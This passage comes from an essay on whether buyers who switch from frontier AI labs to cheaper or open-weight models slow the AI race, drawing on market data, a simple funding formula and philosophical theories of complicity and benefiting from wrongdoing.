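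Mowshowitz suggests several causes that have little to do with open weights. Users disliked some versions of Claude Opus, Anthropic's data retention rules put some customers off Claude Fable, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that AI use drops in the summer, and he expects growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. Astra, which arrived in September, and Anthropic's own price cut could have affected only the last part of the third quarter.

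Customers had also begun to question their bills. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* cites a survey by the consultancy Bain in which 40% of companies reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. One chief financial officer had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. A company could respond by moving to an open model, but it could also use Claude less or choose a smaller version. Anthropic was also short of computing power, which would have limited its sales regardless of demand.

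Anthropic took 61% of spending on Vercel's gateway in June, 65% in July and nearly two-thirds in August, even as open models handled a growing share of tokens. Vercel's customers can switch models more easily than most, but there is no sign that Anthropic lost spending share to open models among them in the first two months of the quarter. The slowdown is therefore weak evidence that open-weight competition is reducing Anthropic's research budget.

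### Can the leading labs keep charging more?

*Moats and Monetization in AI* (2026), by the investment research company Morningstar, argues that they can. Morningstar estimates that labs keep around 80% of what customers pay for frontier models after serving costs. Prices for a fixed level of ability have fallen by more than 90% in under two years, but much of the cost of providing it has fallen too, and customers still pay extra for the most capable model. Morningstar also expects the leading labs to benefit from usage data and bulk discounts on computing power.

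Thompson adds that a lab can make money even when customers see no difference between its model and an open one. In his example, three suppliers make the same product for $10, $15 and $20 a unit. If customers want more than the first two can make, the price settles near $20 and the lowest-cost supplier earns about $10 a unit. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are probably among the lowest-cost suppliers of a given level of ability, because by the time an open model matches one of their older models, they have had months to make that model efficient. Kimi K3, for example, costs less per token than GPT-5.6 Sol but reportedly needs many more tokens to finish the same task.

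Some of the support for these views is weaker than it looks. Morningstar points to two profitable quarters at Anthropic, but the company made an operating loss over the same six months. Thompson expects spending on serving customers to outgrow spending on training, which would make price cuts easier to bear. But in the first half of 2026, Anthropic still spent at least two and a half times as much on compute for research and internal use as on serving its paying customers.

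Morningstar also doubts that American companies and government agencies will run important work on Chinese models, because of national security concerns. Such reluctance would protect frontier labs only if there were no alternatives besides Chinese models. AT&T has moved much of its work to open models without using Chinese ones, and Harvey was willing to build on the Chinese model Kimi K3. Morningstar accepts that wide use of open models by American businesses would undermine its forecast, as would a shift to free models small enough to run on people's own devices.

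Anthropic warns investors that the differences between advanced models may narrow, according to TechCentral.ie. In *Open and closed models are on different exponentials* (2026), Lambert argues that the outcome depends on whether customers will keep paying much more for the best closed models. So far they have, and frontier labs still receive most of the money spent through Vercel's gateway. Anthropic also has enough cash to continue its research through a long period of lower prices. Under those conditions, open-weight models give the labs a reason to move faster and don't yet deprive them of the money to do so. That could change if open models win more of the difficult work. OpenAI would probably be affected before Anthropic because it has thinner margins and a greater need for investors.

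### If the labs had less to spend

Slowing OpenAI and Anthropic would not necessarily slow the frontier by the same amount, because another developer could take the lead. Lambert argues that Kimi K3 should raise people's estimates of the chance that a Chinese lab will do so. Chinese labs have raised far less money than American ones, and he believes they use it more efficiently. But he thinks part of that efficiency comes from catching up, which is cheaper than inventing something new. A lab that overtook its rivals would have to pay for more of its own discoveries.

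Governments could also replace private investment. Ball predicted that if open models dominated, the state might provide AI as public infrastructure, which he called "full AI communism". He wrote that while he worked in government, supporters of open models had lobbied him for a federal data centre costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, where start-ups could train models cheaply and give them away. Stout replied that private companies have supplied free software for decades without the state taking over. Both outcomes are possible, and in either case someone other than a frontier lab's customers would pay for better models.

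Some frontier developers have sources of money besides model sales. Google's share of tokens on Vercel's gateway fell from nearly 40% in April to 11% in July, with much of the loss going to DeepSeek. Google also accounted for most of the fall in the frontier labs' share of spending in July. But its parent company could pay for Gemini research out of advertising profits even if every Gemini customer left for an open model.

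## Does buying any AI raise the value of frontier capability?

Someone who pays no frontier lab may still make the labs' next model more valuable. Suppose a clinic uses an open-weight model to draft letters to patients. It puts its records in order, trains its staff and connects its software to the model. When a lab later releases a model that can also check prescriptions, the clinic is ready to buy it. The clinic has also added to the demand for chips, made nearby clinics worry about falling behind, and given investors another example of a business that depends on AI.

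On this view, cheap AI and frontier AI are complements, and choosing a cheap model only delays a frontier sale. A person who wanted to give the race no help would have to use no AI. The effects could each be small and still add up, but each depends on a different assumption.

### Keeping a frontier model for the hard requests

Many companies use routing, which sends routine requests to cheap models and hard ones to a frontier model. The cheap models make the whole system affordable, and the frontier lab earns money from the hard requests.

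Routing helps a lab only if it brings in work the lab would not otherwise have had. In the earlier example, a company paid OpenAI $1,600 a month to do everything with GPT-6.2 Astra. If it moves 90% of that work to an open-weight model, OpenAI receives $160 and loses $1,440. A second company might have found $1,600 too expensive and used no AI, but be willing to pay for the mixture of models, in which case OpenAI gains $160. OpenAI would need nine such customers to make up for one existing customer who starts routing.

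Much of the interest seems to come from existing customers. Matan Grinberg, whose company Factory sells a coding product that mixes models, said executives were calling him all day about cutting their AI bills, according to the Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times.

A discount on two OpenAI models gives a rough test of whether more use of cheaper models also increases use of frontier models. From 27 July to 14 August 2026, OpenAI sold GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna at half price through OpenRouter. Cuts to its list prices on 30 July brought the total discounts to 60% for Terra and 90% for Luna. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use of Terra rose 5.6 times and daily use of Luna 13.8 times. Use of Sol, the family's top model, which stayed at full price, rose by only 11%.

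If the use of cheap models quickly created hard requests that needed a better model, Sol should have gained more. But nineteen days is a short time to build a system that routes requests between models, and customers could have sent their hard requests to another lab. Use of Anthropic's models on OpenRouter did not rise in the same weeks, so there is no sign that many of those requests went to Anthropic.

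Older data suggest that few companies split their work in this way. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied businesses that use models through Microsoft's cloud. By mid-2025 nearly half used more than one model in a month, up from a quarter two years earlier, but most of those still gave over 90% of their use to a single model. The researchers, some of whom work for Microsoft or Amazon, think the companies were mostly experimenting. Some could still have been routing work between models, because a company can send only 10% of its work to a frontier model and still spend most of its money there. The tools that the Wall Street Journal describes have also spread since then.

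### Moving up to a better model later

People who learn to work with a cheap model gain habits and skills that carry over to a better one. This helps frontier labs if it leads some of those people to buy more expensive models that they would not otherwise have bought.

Prices paid in 2025 give the idea some support. Demirer and colleagues found that models of any given ability became much cheaper, yet the average price customers paid per token on OpenRouter hardly changed. Customers as a group were moving to better models instead of keeping the savings. On a 0-to-1 index of test results, the model used for the median token scored 0.30 in January and 0.44 by the end of the year.

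Most buyers still used models well behind the frontier. In December, 90% of tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or less, while the best model scored above 0.7. The number of customers was also growing rapidly, and new customers who started with good models would raise the averages just as much as existing customers who upgraded.

The clearest upgrades in the study were between models from the same developer. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its use grew almost exactly as fast as use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, while use of rivals' models barely changed. Claude 4 Sonnet then replaced 3.7 at nearly the same price. These customers were switching to a model's successor, not from a cheap model to an expensive one.

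Moves from open models to closed ones look rarer. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student thesis at New York University, estimates that when one product's price rises by 1%, use of another product of the same type (open or closed) rises by about 0.126% on average. Use of a product of the other type rises by only 0.008%. Someone who has settled on open models therefore seems more likely to try another open model than a closed one.

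That result has two weaknesses. The method divided the market only into open and closed models, so it cannot show whether dividing it into cheap and expensive models would have explained the pattern just as well. It also measured reactions to price changes over a few months, while a business might take years to outgrow a cheap model.

MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*, an account of a workshop for economists, reports the surprising finding that users of older models on OpenRouter often stay with them, although switching there takes almost no effort. Testing a replacement may cost more than it seems to, or customers may have built their software around one model. Some of a company's spending on its first AI system, such as organising its data, makes a later upgrade cheaper, but spending on tuning and testing a particular model gives the company a reason to keep it.

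None of these studies follows the same customers over time to see whether they move from cheap models to expensive ones, so none tests the argument directly. The effect is also probably weak for people who switch on principle, because they have already decided not to upgrade. It could be stronger for a business, because its next head of technology may not share that principle.

### Chips and data centres

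Demand for chips to run cheap models helps frontier labs only if it leaves them with more or cheaper computing power than they would otherwise have had.

Chips are currently scarce. In *There's not enough AI*, Tunguz (2026) quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, calling the demand his company already has for 2028 "striking", and Nvidia's Jensen Huang saying that cloud companies' graphics chips were sold out. While the shortage lasts, a business that rents chips to run an open-weight model leaves fewer for the labs and helps keep prices high, which probably hinders the labs.

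Chipmakers and cloud companies can add capacity over several years. Citadel Securities (2026), a trading firm, argued in June that falling token prices need not reduce demand for AI infrastructure, because low prices can lead to new uses even as customers move to more efficient models. Use would have to grow faster than the computing power needed per token falls. The firm says this happens when demand responds strongly to price, but it did not measure that response.

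Morningstar points out that companies commit to buying chips, power and buildings on the assumption that someone can sell AI at an attractive return. If cheap models pushed returns down far enough, investors might pay for fewer data centres even while people used more tokens.

A very large and profitable market for cheap AI could therefore give frontier labs more chips in the end, but one person running a small model on a laptop adds almost nothing to demand for data-centre chips.

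### Pressure on rivals

Suppose an accountancy firm uses a cheap model to prepare tax returns and lowers its fees. Its competitors may decide that they need AI too. If they buy a frontier model, the first firm's purchase has led to a frontier sale. But they could also buy the same cheap model, which they have just seen work.

Competitors have more reason to buy the best model in fields where better answers win customers. Demirer and colleagues used the same index of test results to compare the models people used for different tasks in late 2025. The average score was 0.51 for programming, 0.47 for science, 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation. A software company that adopts cheap AI might start a contest that ends with everyone paying for a frontier model, while a translation agency probably would not.

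Citadel Securities expects the most demanding uses of frontier models to concentrate among companies that can afford them and have hard enough problems, while simpler models serve most of the economy. If so, most businesses' competitors would have little need for a frontier model.

The cost of getting started also limits how far the pressure spreads. MIT FutureTech gives the example of a bank that wants a chatbot to replace its customer service staff. The bank first has to tune a model on its own data and arrange the computing power, and this may not be worth the money if few customers will use the chatbot. A small bank could therefore be right not to adopt one, even after seeing a larger competitor succeed with it.

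No one has directly measured whether a company's adoption of a cheap model leads its competitors to buy more frontier AI. A researcher would have to show that the competitors bought more afterward, and rule out the possibility that all the companies were reacting to the same news. Private individuals have no competitors, so the argument hardly applies to them.

### Proof to investors that AI sells

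Any successful use of AI might encourage investors to put more money into frontier labs, but only if they see the use of cheap or open models as good news for those labs. Some evidence suggests that they do not.

In *AI Premium* (2026), Borri, Tsyvinski and Liu used OpenRouter's records of 380 trillion tokens to study how AI use relates to share prices. They combined weekly growth in tokens, spending and active users from January 2024 to April 2026 into one measure (Michigan Public, *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age*, 2026), then identified companies whose shares tended to rise when it rose. An investor who bought the shares most closely tied to AI use and bet against those least closely tied would have earned about 0.64% a week.

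The researchers repeated the exercise with different kinds of use. The extra return was large for use of closed models, use by paying and experienced customers, and use with long prompts. They found no extra return for casual use or use of open-weight models. Shareholders seem to have rewarded companies for their connection to the kind of AI that frontier labs sell, but not to open models.

This is the best available evidence, but it is indirect. It covers listed companies, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was listed during those months. A return of 0.64% a week compounds to about 39% a year, which is probably due largely to the AI boom and may not last. The study also doesn't show that more use of any kind leads investors to fund a lab.

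Some investors may even see a shift to cheaper models as a bad sign. An index from the data company Silicon Data, which tracks the price and mix of tokens that customers use, fell in the first half of 2026, and Citadel Securities suggested that this was partly because customers were moving to cheaper models. Buying a small model from a frontier lab is different, because the payment appears in the lab's own revenue.

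### When a cheap model costs a lab a sale

The opposite argument is that cheap and frontier models are substitutes, so the frontier lab loses a sale when a cheap model does the job well enough. By June more than 500 organisations on OpenRouter had replaced a closed model with an open one, according to Hindustan Times. Lindy, which moved its email and calendar work to DeepSeek, told the newspaper it had saved millions of dollars.

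Some of that work may never go back to frontier models. Once a system sorts email reliably, its owner has little reason to buy a new model, even a much better one. "You don't need a model that knows quantum gravity," said Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University.

The summer discount shows how cheap models can win business from other companies. Terra and Luna together rose from 0.7% to 7.8% of OpenRouter's tokens, and OpenRouter calculates that about three-quarters of that gain in share came from developers other than OpenAI. But most developers' models handled more tokens than before because total use was growing, so a smaller share does not always mean a lost sale.

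Two earlier releases seem to have drawn very little use away from other models. Demirer and colleagues studied Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, which were both fast and cheap. Each quickly gained many users in 2025, with no visible fall in the use of other leading models, and the researchers concluded that the two had enlarged the market. They compared use in the 20 days before and after each release, so they could have missed a slower shift. Grok was also free in a popular coding tool, which must have attracted work that nobody would have paid Anthropic to do.

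A lab could lose many customers to open models but a much smaller share of its income, because the customers who leave first may also be worth the least to it. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* describes an economic model in which people who gain little from AI choose a cheap open model and those who gain most stay with the premium closed one. The closed lab then lowers its prices for those in between to stop them from leaving or splitting their work between the two.

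### A simple model of a switch

A short formula can combine the sale a lab loses with the help it gets indirectly:

- S is the number of dollars a buyer was spending on a frontier model.
- T is the number of dollars the buyer spends on below-frontier AI after switching.
- m is the share of a frontier dollar that is left for research.
- k is the amount of frontier research money that a below-frontier dollar brings about indirectly, through all five effects together.

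Switching removes mS of research money and adds kT, a net change of kT − mS. For someone who would otherwise use no AI, there is no frontier payment to lose, so the change is kT.

Suppose S is $100 and m is 0.66, the share of revenue that Anthropic had left in the first half of 2026 after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. Let k be 0.1, a figure chosen only for illustration. If the cheap model does the same work for $20, switching to it changes research money by 0.1 × 20 − 0.66 × 100, or −$64. The buyer still adds $2 compared with using no AI. If the low price leads the buyer to do ten times as much work, T becomes $200. Switching then reduces research money by $46, and the buyer adds $20 compared with using no AI.

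Nobody has measured k, but the formula implies that a switch stops helping when k reaches mS/T. When T is $20, k would have to reach 3.3, meaning each dollar spent on cheap AI led to about $3.30 of frontier research. When T is $200, a k of 0.33 would be enough.

Any AI use may help the race compared with using no AI, even if k is very small, but that can still be a poor reason to keep paying a frontier lab. The value of k could also be negative. If cheap models force frontier labs to lower their prices, or make investors doubt those labs, a dollar spent on a below-frontier model could reduce frontier research even compared with using no AI.

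The value of m is also uncertain. It is an average, and the loss from one departing customer could be smaller, because a lab short of computing power might sell that customer's capacity to someone else. If the lab lost only 10 cents of research money for each dollar that left, m would be 0.1. With k at 0.1 and T at $200, switching would then add $10 to frontier research. But m leaves out the investors' money that frontier revenue attracts, and counting it would strengthen the case for switching.

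k is higher for a buyer who switches to a frontier lab's own small model, because part of T goes directly to the lab. If the lab keeps 66 cents of each of those dollars as well, k is at least 0.66, before counting any indirect effects. Switching still reduces research money by about $53 when T is $20, but increases it by $66 when T is $200, because the buyer is then paying the same lab twice as much.

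### Does cheaper AI lead people to use more?

The result therefore depends heavily on how much more people use AI when it gets cheaper. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because they made steam power worth using for more purposes. Economists call this a rebound effect, or the Jevons paradox when the extra use outweighs the original saving.

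*Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, distinguishes direct from indirect rebounds. In a direct rebound, people use a system more because it has become more efficient. In an indirect rebound, they use the time or money they save for something else. For example, a household robot might free time that its owner uses to travel. Similarly, a company could save money by using an open-weight model and spend it on Claude for its programmers.

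Economists measure the direct response by price elasticity, the percentage change in use when the price changes by 1%. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) explains that total spending rises after a price cut only if the elasticity is greater than 1 in size. The paper divides the response into two parts: businesses sell more of what they make with AI, and they redesign their products to use more tokens each, for example by having an agent check its work several times.

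A large rebound is not inevitable. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), which discusses using AI to evaluate work, says the size of the rebound depends on demand, substitution and other costs. If an employee has to review everything a model writes, the review may cost far more than the tokens, in which case cheaper tokens will do little to increase use.

Total use of AI has grown as prices have fallen. Malik Ahmed Khan, a Morningstar analyst quoted by TechCentral.ie, said that even a further 90% price cut would not shrink total spending on AI as long as use keeps growing at its current pace. For that to be true, use would have to grow at least tenfold while prices fell by 90%. But Khan assumes this growth, so his remark is not evidence that low prices caused it. People also use more AI because the models have improved and because they have found more uses for them.

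#### What the studies find

Three studies of OpenRouter's customers give very different answers.

| Study | What it compares | Extra use when the price is 1% lower |
|---|---|---|
| *State of AI* | Different models with different prices | 0.05% to 0.07% |
| Lisk | Each developer's models, grouped by tier, from week to week | About 0.8% |
| Demirer and colleagues | The same open model at different providers | About 1.1% |

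The lowest estimate comes from *State of AI* (2026), an analysis of 100 trillion tokens. It probably understates the effect of a price cut, because expensive models tend to be better, and their quality attracts customers the price would otherwise put off.

Demirer and colleagues avoid that problem by studying providers that run the same model at different prices. Their estimate is too high for the market as a whole, because a provider that lowers its price also takes customers from other providers. OpenRouter sends some requests to cheaper providers automatically. The researchers therefore think total use responds much less than their estimate, and they see little scope for a Jevons paradox in the short run. They say it could still appear over several years, since companies take time to decide how to use AI.

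Lisk's estimate falls between the others but depends on how much AI use he assumes takes place outside OpenRouter. When he assumed a smaller outside market, the estimated response rose from 0.78% to 1.10%.

The apparent rebound was much larger when Terra and Luna were discounted on OpenRouter, but the discount probably caused only part of it. Luna's price fell by 90% for most of the period and its use rose to 13.8 times its earlier level, so spending on it rose by roughly 40%. Spending on Terra more than doubled. Both models had launched less than three weeks before the discount and would probably have gained users anyway. Some customers may also have moved existing work from OpenAI's own service to get the lower price.

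A further reason for caution is that combined daily use of the two models rose after the half-price offer ended. Over the following six days it was 38% higher than during the offer, even though both prices had doubled. OpenRouter found that only 32% of the customers who had used either model during the discount kept using one, so those who stayed must have been much heavier users. Low prices may have helped these customers discover the models, but price cannot explain why use kept rising.

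#### How much would a switch have to increase use?

The table puts the estimates into the formula, although they describe smaller price changes than the drop from a frontier model to a cheap one. It assumes the cheap model costs a fifth as much for the same work, and keeps m at 0.66 and k at 0.1.

| Change in use | New spending (T) | Compared with staying at the frontier | Compared with using no AI | k at which switching stops helping |
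|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 | −$64 | +$2 | 3.3 |
| 3.5 times, at Lisk's estimate | $70 | −$59 | +$7 | 0.94 |
| 6 times, at Demirer and colleagues' estimate | $119 | −$54 | +$12 | 0.55 |
| 10 times | $200 | −$46 | +$20 | 0.33 |

Use would grow tenfold only if the elasticity were about 1.4, which is higher than any of the three studies found. A single company's use can still grow that fast. Tinder's expected AI bill rose tenfold in about half a year, but this was before it turned to open models, so cheap tokens were not the cause.

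An individual is much less likely to undo the effect of switching. In the earlier example, someone cancels a $20-a-month subscription and runs a small model on a computer they already own, using about $29 of electricity a year. For that switch not to reduce frontier research, each dollar spent on electricity would have to lead to more than $5 of research spending at the labs.

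## Does switching lessen a buyer's moral responsibility?

A buyer can have a moral reason to leave a frontier lab even if leaving changes nothing, and can slow the race slightly without deserving credit for it. The accounts of responsibility below all assume that the race is wrong, for example because it exposes people to serious risk without their consent. A buyer who thinks the race is dangerous but justified would not see switching as withdrawing from a wrong.

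Suppose the owner of a small publishing firm spends $1,600 a month on GPT-6.2 Astra to edit manuscripts. She believes the race is wrong, and she moves all the work to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which she buys from an independent inference provider.

### Responsibility for what a buyer causes

The simplest view is that people are responsible only for harm they help to cause. In *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, Pauer-Studer (2018) describes two principles behind this view, taken from the philosopher Christopher Kutz. Under the Individual Difference Principle, a person is accountable for a harm only if their actions affected whether it happened. Under the Control Principle, a person is accountable only for events they can control. The publisher cannot control what OpenAI trains next, and her payments have probably made no difference to it.

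A small chance of making a large difference can still matter. Suppose a lab orders another $660 million of research computing each time its yearly revenue forecast rises by $1 billion. A customer who spends $19,200 a year has about a 1 in 52,000 chance of triggering an order. She almost certainly won't trigger one, but multiplying that chance by $660 million gives an expected contribution of about $12,700, the same as if the lab had spent 66% of her money on research.

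The real chance may be much lower, because a lab with plenty of cash and long chip contracts might ignore a small change in its forecast. That would shrink the publisher's expected contribution, but she would still bear some responsibility unless it fell to zero.

On this view, switching reduces her responsibility in proportion to the research it can be expected to prevent. Her use of Kimi slightly offsets this reduction if demand for cheap AI helps the labs, but nobody has measured that effect. Switching does not reduce her responsibility for the money she has already paid.

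### Taking part in a shared project

Kutz thinks the two principles leave out too much. If a thousand people commit a wrong together, and it would still have happened if any one of them had stayed away, each could say that they made no difference. In *Complicity* (2000), Kutz argues that a proper understanding of collective action requires individual responsibility. Under his Complicity Principle, people are accountable for what a group does when they intentionally take part, whatever difference they make themselves.

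Taking part requires what Kutz calls a participatory intention, which is the intention to do one's share of something in order to achieve it together with others. In his example, one friend buys wine and another buys cheese so that they can have a picnic together, though neither purchase is enough for a picnic by itself.

The publisher bought Astra to edit manuscripts and did not want to help OpenAI build Astra's successor. Kutz does not always accept this kind of defence. He imagines Miriam, a pacifist who works in a university laboratory funded by the American Defense Department. She researches technology that will probably end up in weapons. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the department's project, whatever she tells herself.

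A customer is in a different position, because editing manuscripts makes complete sense without reference to OpenAI's research plans. The publisher therefore probably never took part in the race in Kutz's sense, so it would have no participation to end by switching.

Some customers do take part in the race. A person might subscribe because they want OpenAI to reach artificial general intelligence first, or volunteer to test its unreleased models. That person would have to leave entirely to stop participating. If they moved 90% of their work elsewhere and still paid OpenAI $160 a month to support its mission, they would be as accountable as before under Kutz's principle, because it ignores the size of the contribution.

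Buyers have an incentive to describe their purchases innocently. Pauer-Studer objects that Kutz relies too much on whether a person can keep believing such a description, because some people are very good at deceiving themselves. She asks instead whether the description is coherent, given the person's professional role and their institution's aims. A start-up that advertises each new frontier model as an upgrade to its own product can hardly claim to have nothing to do with the race. The publisher can make that claim more easily, because her profession does not depend on the labs' progress.

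### Grading a contribution

Customers often contribute to things they don't want to be part of. In *On complicity and compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2017) define complicity as a secondary contribution to a wrong that somebody else commits. The contribution must be at least potentially causal. They also consider whether aid workers may supply a warlord in order to feed the hungry.

*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their 2013 book, gives their formula for blame:

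blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

- **Responsibility** depends on whether the person acted voluntarily, knew they were contributing and knew that the act they contributed to was wrong.
- **Badness** is how bad the main wrong is.
- **Contribution** depends on how central the person's act was, how close it came to the harm, whether they could reverse it and what part they had in the planning.
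- **Shared purpose** is how far the person has the same aims as the wrongdoer.

The publisher chose Astra freely and knew what she was helping to fund, so her responsibility is high. She also thinks the race is very bad. She does not share OpenAI's purpose, but the first half of the formula does not require her to, so she can be complicit even though she only wanted her manuscripts edited.

The publisher's contribution is small. Lepora and Goodin call a contribution essential if the wrong could not have happened without it in any similar situation, which is plainly untrue of her $1,600. At most it is potentially essential, because OpenAI's plans might depend on it in some unlikely circumstances, such as a forecast that falls just short. But she pays the lab directly, which makes her subscription a closer contribution than paying a printer who subscribes to ChatGPT. She is therefore less complicit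 in her printer's subscription than in her own, which helps to answer people who say boycotts are pointless because every supplier uses AI somewhere.

When a buyer switches, her contribution falls almost to zero, and her blame falls with it because contribution is one of the factors the formula multiplies. The formula can't give actual amounts of blame, since nobody can measure badness or shared purpose. But it fits customers better than Kutz's principle because it covers people who knowingly help without joining in.

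### A buyer who only wants to save money

Now suppose another publisher makes the same switch because Kimi is cheaper. OpenAI loses $1,600 a month either way, so on the causal view the two publishers reduce their responsibility equally as long as neither returns to OpenAI. The second is more likely to return if OpenAI lowers its prices.

Under Lepora and Goodin's formula, switching can reduce the two publishers' blame by different amounts. Suppose both keep a tenth of their work on Astra, the worried publisher for her hardest manuscripts, and the cost-cutter admires OpenAI's ambitions. If each factor runs from 0 to 1, and responsibility and badness are 1 for both, each publisher's contribution falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The worried publisher has no shared purpose with OpenAI, so her blame also falls from 0.1 to 0.01, or by 90%. If the cost-cutter's shared purpose adds 0.5, his blame falls from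 0.6 to 0.51, or by 15%.

The numbers are invented, and setting responsibility at 1 is probably unfair to the admirer. If he doesn't believe the race is wrong, his responsibility is lower, unless he ought to know better. Switching therefore makes the most moral difference for buyers who already think they should switch, while a buyer who has never heard the case against the race may bear no blame before or after switching.

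| What the buyer does | Responsibility for effects | Kutz | Lepora and Goodin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves 90% of the work to save money | Falls by about 90% | Unchanged if the buyer was taking part in the lab's project | Falls, but any shared purpose still counts |
| Moves all the work to save money | Falls almost to zero | Ends, if there was any | Falls almost to zero, unless the buyer still contributes in some other way |
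| Moves all the work because the race is wrong | The same as for saving money | Ends, if there was any, and the buyer has rejected the project | The same as for saving money, with no shared purpose left |

A buyer who switches models only to save money is less responsible for the frontier race afterward, but he hasn't taken a stand against it, so he doesn't deserve praise for opposing it.

### Enjoying the results without paying

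A person who runs an open-weight model at home can avoid paying any lab and still benefit from the frontier race. If the developer distilled the model from Claude or GPT, its users benefit from abilities that the frontier labs' customers and investors paid for. Outsiders cannot tell how much distillation contributed to a given model, but the moral problem remains even if it contributed only a little.

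Using a model in a way that contributes nothing to the frontier race is not complicity in Lepora and Goodin's sense, which requires contributing to a wrong. If such use is wrong, it must be because benefiting from the race is itself wrong.

#### Butt's case against keeping the benefit

Butt, in *On Benefiting from Injustice*, imagines four people who each farm a quarter of an island. One secretly diverts an underground river towards her own land, but she gets the engineering wrong, ruining her own crop and one neighbour's and doubling another neighbour's harvest from 200 kilos to 400. She then dies, and the neighbour with no crop will starve without help. The fourth islander works much harder than the rest and has 700 kilos, so she could most easily spare the food. Butt nevertheless thinks the neighbour whose harvest doubled has a special reason to help, although she did nothing wrong.

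He argues that people who condemn an injustice must be willing to undo its effects, even when those effects have favoured them. If they refuse to give up the gains, "the refusal undermines the condemnation." This applies closely to a boycotter who says nobody should have built such systems but still uses one.

Butt writes about benefits that people receive without choosing them, but the boycotter chose to download her model, which makes her position harder to defend. Even Robert Fullinwider, a philosopher who rejects duties arising from unchosen benefits, accepts that someone who knowingly and voluntarily profits from a wrong may be "less than innocent" of it.

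#### Whom would giving it up help?

Unlike giving the harvest to the starving neighbour, deleting Kimi does nothing for the people whom the race puts at risk. This difference matters on Butt's own account. His later article *'A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable'* holds that people have a duty to give up an avoidable benefit when doing so would lessen or repair the harm, not that keeping one is always wrong. Some philosophers go further and hold that keeping a benefit is wrong only when it prolongs the harm, as keeping stolen money prolongs the owner's loss. Running a copied model at home does not prolong anyone's risk.

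The law also restricts some benefits because they come from wrongdoing. Cornell and Light, in *Wrongful Benefit & Arctic Drilling*, find a general principle behind rules that stop murderers from inheriting and restrict trade in "conflict diamonds", which armed groups sell to pay for wars. But a person who downloads a free model and tells nobody has neither committed the wrong, as the murderer did, nor helped to pay for more wrongdoing, as someone who buys a conflict diamond may.

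If Anthropic's accusations are true, Moonshot used fraudulent accounts to take output from Anthropic's models for distillation. Butt's principle would then suggest that a boycotter who uses Moonshot's model owes compensation to Anthropic, the lab she is trying to avoid. The sum would be tiny if it covered only the output. At 2,000 tokens a reply, the replies Moonshot allegedly took would cost about $136,000 at Anthropic's current prices, or $1.36 for each of 100,000 users. Anthropic's loss from the extra competition could be much larger, but someone who objects to the race would probably not think she should compensate Anthropic for that.

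Butt also limits how much a beneficiary can owe. In one of his examples, a trick leads a crew to resurface the wrong driveway, which costs the neighbour who hired them £500. If that driveway's owner would have paid only £200 for the work, he owes no more than £200, because a larger payment would leave him worse off than if the trick had never happened. Similarly, someone who would pay $15 a month for a model they got free could owe at most $15 a month. Donating to work that reduces the risks of AI seems the closest substitute for paying the people who are owed.

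Benefiting without contributing therefore seems a weak reason to condemn private use of an open-weight model. It does give the user some reason to help the people at risk, and a good reason not to claim that switching removes all moral responsibility.

### What released weights make possible

A buyer who switches from a closed lab to an open-weight model may be supporting a practice that has its own dangers. A developer cannot recall a model's weights after releasing them, and Özcan and colleagues warn that users can cheaply remove the safeguards by training the model further. Even well-meaning users can weaken the safeguards by accident while adapting a model, and standard tests often miss the change. Licences offer little protection. People allegedly used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes even though the terms forbade it.

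Developers also differ in how much they test. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found that Meta had released its most advanced open-weight models without publicly assessing them against its own safety framework. The French developer Mistral had published rules for filtering what users type but no further testing of what its models could do. Both companies may have improved since. The researchers had seen no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models by then, but did not take this as evidence of safety.

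Less dramatic misuse is already common. Atkinson lists disinformation, sexual images made without consent and images of child abuse. He criticizes supporters of open models who treat these harms as signs of an immature technology that more open research would fix. In his view, openness doesn't excuse a developer from the standards that apply to everyone else.

These dangers matter most to a buyer who left the frontier labs because she fears the spread of powerful AI. She would be moving her support from companies that can at least cut off an abusive customer, perhaps to one that can't.

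#### Does one more user add to the danger?

Kimi's weights are already public when the publisher starts using it, so she cannot have caused their release. Lepora and Goodin distinguish contributing to a wrong from condoning it afterwards, and treat condoning as complicity only when it encourages more wrongdoing. Downloading a model privately barely encourages its developer, unlike praising the model publicly or paying the developer to run it.

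A manuscript editor who switches to an open-weight model may harm nobody by using it, since she has no reason to remove its safeguards. A criminal who wants the model can download it whether or not she does.

Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, doubts that closed models are as controllable as they seem. He is the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which signed the July letter in favour of open weights. He argues that a lab can cut off only its own customers, and that the people Amodei worries about were never customers. He also points out that the software around a model largely determines its effects, since one developer could use a model for a nurses' advice line and another could use the same model for a telephone scam.

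His argument about cutting off access works for models that are already public, but it is weaker as a defence of releasing the next one. If no open model could do what a criminal wanted, the criminal would have to become a lab's customer, and the lab could watch for abuse and stop it. Outside scrutiny has a similar limit. Researchers can find a fault in an open model and the developer can publish a better version, but nobody can make people replace their existing copies.

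These replies are a stronger defence of the ordinary user than of the developer. A user can reduce her remaining support for risky releases by choosing a developer that publishes its safety tests, or by using a small model. A model that fits on a laptop will usually be less capable of serious harm than one with nearly 3 trillion parameters, though Özcan and colleagues regard size as an imperfect guide to danger.

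### Leaving with a reason

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways customers can respond to a company they are unhappy with. They can stop buying, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. When customers leave, managers learn that something is wrong, but often not what it is. Complaining takes more effort, but managers learn what the customer wants.

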